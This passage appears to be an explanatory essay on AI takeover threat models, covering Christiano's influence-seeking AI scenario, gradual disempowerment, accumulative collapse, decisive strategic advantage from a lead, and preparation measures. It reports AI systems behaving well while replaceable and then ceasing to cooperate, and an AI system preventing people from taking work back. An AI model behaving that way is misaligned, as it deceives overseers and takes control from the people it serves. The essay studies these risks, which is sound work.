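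The bang starts with AI systems that seek influence for its own sake. Training might favour them, because doing well at the assigned task is a good way to gain influence. They would mostly behave well while people could still replace them. Some would fail early and visibly, but if developers promptly fixed every small failure, they might never see a medium-sized one that convinced them of the larger danger.

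Eventually society might depend on so many automated systems that it couldn't recover if they failed together. A war or a serious cyberattack could then set off a chain of failures, and influence-seeking systems would have less reason to keep cooperating. Christiano says he doesn't know how often training would produce such systems, but finds it very plausible that it would by default. He thinks both problems get worse when progress is fast, but they would scare him even if people had several years to respond.

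### How people could lose influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a loss of control that doesn't require any AI to seek power. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well today partly because people vote and choose what to buy and, less obviously, because all three depend on human work and thought.

In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of output, and workers have received around 60% of output for over a century. Companies make what people want because people have money to spend, which most of them earn because companies need their labour. If AI can do the work more cheaply, competition will push companies to use it, and much of that income will stop reaching workers. The change can start before the AI is ready. People won't spend years training for a job they expect to disappear,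 so employers will find fewer skilled workers and have more reason to automate. In one scenario from Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise at first and then collapse before AI has taken over every task.

Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so even dictators have a reason to keep some public support. A government funded mainly by taxes on AI companies would have less need to listen to its citizens, much like one funded by oil revenue. Automated forces might also carry out orders that soldiers and police officers could refuse.

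Culture has had a similar limit, because ideas that badly damaged their communities tended to disappear when those communities failed. AI systems could create such ideas and pass them to one another without depending on healthy human communities. Kulveit and colleagues see a small early example in "Sydney", the volatile persona that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in 2023. Users posted its conversations online, where they became training data for later models, and even models from other companies can easily take on the same persona.

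Kulveit and colleagues argue that if a government protects people from a failing economy by taxing AI and paying everyone an income, it moves the problem from the economy to the state without solving it. Citizens then depend more on the government, while the government depends less on them.

People could lose influence while becoming better off. Suppose total output grows by 5% a year and people's income by 2%, with the rest going to activities that AI directs. After 50 years, people are 2.7 times as rich, but their share of output has fallen to 23% of what it was. Kulveit and colleagues call this *relative disempowerment*. In *absolute disempowerment*, AI systems outbid people for land and energy, and people struggle to meet basic needs.

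### Sudden collapse after a slow build-up

Slow damage can also end in a sudden disaster. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes two routes to extinction or permanent collapse. A *decisive* risk comes from one abrupt, overwhelming event, such as a superintelligent AI seizing control. An *accumulative* risk builds up through many smaller disruptions that weaken society, until one more shock causes an irreversible collapse.

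Kasirzadeh's example takes place in 2040. AI-generated propaganda has made public debate nearly impossible, and automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Governments watch their citizens closely, and few citizens trust their government. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity across three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, and governments that no longer trust one another can't organise a joint response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

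A slow decline can leave a system unable to withstand a shock that it would have survived earlier. Suppose an electricity grid has 20% spare capacity and loses two percentage points of it each year. After two years, the reserve is 16% and the grid can survive a sudden 15% loss of supply. After three years, the reserve is 14% and the same loss causes a blackout. An investigator who looked only at the day of the blackout would blame the shock and might miss the years of decline.

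One objection is that many civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity's prospects. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and cites how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that disruption can spread worldwide, but economies recovered from it, so it is weak evidence that the world couldn't recover from a collapse. The argument for lasting weakness is therefore stronger than the argument for permanent collapse.

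### Would the powerful lose power too?

Critics of gradual disempowerment ask why it would affect everyone. If AIs do what their owners want, the people who run governments and AI companies should remain in charge. Davidson raises this objection in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), although he accepts that culture becomes more dangerous once it no longer has to keep people productive. In the LessWrong discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, one commenter imagines AI-run companies that still pay their profits to shareholders, who can spend the money as they like. Power would then become concentrated in a few people rather than pass to AI.

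In a discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, one of the paper's authors replied that giving everyone a loyal AI representative might not be enough, because people can still fail to act together. Suppose ten countries each gain 5% by handing more decisions to AI, but each handover costs all ten countries 1%. A country that hands over more decisions gains a net 4%, whatever the others do. An honest AI adviser could therefore tell every government that this was its best choice, but if all ten did it, each would gain 5% and lose 10%.

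Good advisers could also see the trap and help negotiate a treaty. The disagreement is therefore about whether people would ask for such advice, follow it and trust one another to keep the agreement. Another commenter in the LessWrong discussion worries that an AI serving people's immediate wishes won't make them wiser.

The critics are probably right that everyone, including the owners, would lose power only if AI disobeyed or cooperation failed severely. But the case for worrying about most people's influence is much stronger, because they could lose it without either of these happening. A small group that owned the AI and no longer needed anyone else's labour could ignore other people even if every AI followed its instructions.

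Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh treat people as far too passive. Both accounts contain many feedback loops that make matters worse but none that slow the decline. Workers have resisted new technology before. English textile workers broke machines in 1811–12, farm labourers did the same in the 1830s, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023, partly over AI. Many of the workers AI threatens are highly skilled professionals, who may find it easier to organise. Countries will also respond differently, since the European Union has stronger protections for workers than the United States, and China's government has more control over companies.

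This is a good reason to doubt a smooth, worldwide decline, but resistance may not succeed. Jedlička acknowledges that the machine-breakers' direct effect was often short-lived. Kulveit and colleagues expect that AI-assisted police will make protest harder and that countries that restrict AI will lose ground to those that don't. Jedlička also warns that fear of advanced AI could cause serious conflict before the technology arrives. Gradual technical progress could therefore still cause sudden political change.

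### Could people reverse course?

As long as people write the laws, they can in principle vote to take work back from AI, but the more work they have handed over, the harder that decision is to carry out. If AI produces 5% of output, switching it off would cause a loss about the size of a severe recession. If it produces half, people would lose half of the economy's output, perhaps including much of its food and electricity.

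Human skills may also be gone. If 5% of the people who know how to do a job leave each year and nobody replaces them, only 36% remain after 20 years. A country might then need years to train new workers, with few experienced people left to teach them.

On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano described a world that had delegated its work to the equivalent of 100 billion AI employees. People would have no other way to get the work done, and the AI system as a whole would be powerful enough to stop them from taking the work back. In *What failure looks like*, he imagines military leaders giving an order that nobody carries out. Their attempt to restore control depends on the same automated systems and fails in the same way.

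Legal authority can outlast real power. British monarchs still formally approve every law, but none has refused since 1708. The monarchy didn't lose its power quietly, though. Parliament's supporters executed one king in 1649, and another fled the country in 1688. People who hold real power usually notice when they are losing it, and they often fight. This history therefore doesn't support the claim that nobody would notice formal power becoming empty.

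For now, most of the economy could easily go back to working without AI, because AI accounted for at most a few percent of American working hours in 2024. Slow adoption helps to preserve that option, but it helps much less if organisations use the extra time to dismiss the staff and dismantle the procedures they would need to go back.

### What is a six-month lead worth?

A gradual takeoff might also leave one company or country far more powerful than the rest. Barnett accepted this possibility, citing rifles, which improved slowly but still helped European countries conquer much of the world. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) gave at least a 30% chance that a single AI project would become able to take over the world, even if AI resembled the Industrial Revolution sped up 10 to 100 times.

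He argued that since the Industrial Revolution, a 30-year technological lead would often have been enough to defeat everyone else. Germany in 1939, for example, could probably have beaten the whole world of 1910. If progress were ten to 100 times faster, a lead of between three years and about four months should have the same effect. The value of a lead depends on how fast capability doubles:

advantage = 2^(length of lead ÷ doubling time)

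| Doubling time | 7 months | 3.6 months | 1 month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage from a six-month lead | 1.8 times | 3.2 times | 64 times |

These figures compare levels of capability, and an AI with a time horizon 64 times as long wouldn't necessarily make its owner 64 times as powerful. But the same delay matters far more when progress is fast.

The argument assumes that the leader can keep its discoveries secret while using everyone else's published work. Kokotajlo thought leaks and spying wouldn't speed up as much as research, because people would still do both. Soviet spies were inside the project that built the first American atomic bombs, but the Soviet Union still took four more years to test one. Kokotajlo also expected investors or governments to support the leader for years, so it wouldn't have to sell products that competitors could copy.

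About a year and a half later, Kokotajlo wrote in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that his original argument was wrong. ("DSA" stands for decisive strategic advantage.) He had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If the leader has 100 secret ideas and its nearest rival gains 200 ideas a year, the rival needs six months to catch up. If faster research gives the rival 2,000 ideas a year, it needs only 18 days.

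The 64-fold advantage therefore requires the lead to stay at six months while progress speeds up. This can happen if every project relies on its own discoveries, since a follower then passes through the same stages six months after the leader. If most progress comes from shared ideas, the follower speeds up along with the leader and the lead shrinks. An advantage that stayed at 1.8-fold would equal a six-month lead at the seven-month doubling time but only a 26-day lead at the one-month doubling time.

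Kokotajlo still thought that a company doing about 30% of the important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years could probably gain a decisive advantage. It might do so by gaining control of a government, for example through lobbying, rather than by fighting one. Recent evidence on secrecy is mixed. Anthropic's redactions from METR's report suggest that companies keep valuable ideas to themselves. But OpenAI and Google announced their Olympiad golds within days of each other, so secrecy hasn't always produced a long lead.

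### Preparing at different speeds

The faster AI improves, the more it changes while people prepare. The European Union's AI Act took a little over three years to go from proposal to law. Over three years, time horizons grow about 35-fold if they double every seven months, but about 1,000-fold if they double every 3.6 months. Lawmakers could therefore write rules for today's systems that take effect in a very different world.

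Measures that involve whole populations or many governments need years of warning. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces a path from widespread use of AI to lost jobs and then to people who can't afford basic needs. It places much of the remedy late on that path, in managing how society adopts AI and making sure people can still meet their needs. Governments need longer to design and pass new taxes and income support than the few months a fast takeoff might allow.

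Measuring people's influence also takes years, because one year's figures can't show a trend. Governments would therefore have to start collecting data before they saw a problem. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of output, the share of major corporate decisions that AI mostly makes, and how complex laws have become. They also propose requiring human oversight of critical decisions, but they expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps, because the more profit a rule prevents, the more reason companies have to evade it. They say nobody yet has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

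International agreements need time for negotiation and inspections. Kokotajlo and his co-authors propose one in a plan called "AI 2040", which he discussed on a Lawfare podcast. The United States and China would make their AI research highly transparent to each other, so that neither felt it had to race. This openness would also reduce the secrecy that a large lead depends on, though it could help those behind catch up. Kasirzadeh recommends central controls on the most advanced AI, similar to those on nuclear weapons, and a network of agencies that monitor each sector for smaller harms and share their findings.

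Other measures are useful whether change is fast or slow, provided that people put them in place early. Companies can protect their models from theft and practise shutting them down. Hospitals and power companies can keep enough trained staff to run essential services without AI. These preparations would limit the damage in a sudden crisis and keep it practical to change course during a slow decline. Companies can report near misses as well as accidents. When a developer fixes a small failure before it causes harm, others lose a warning they might have needed, unless the developer publishes a report they can learn from.
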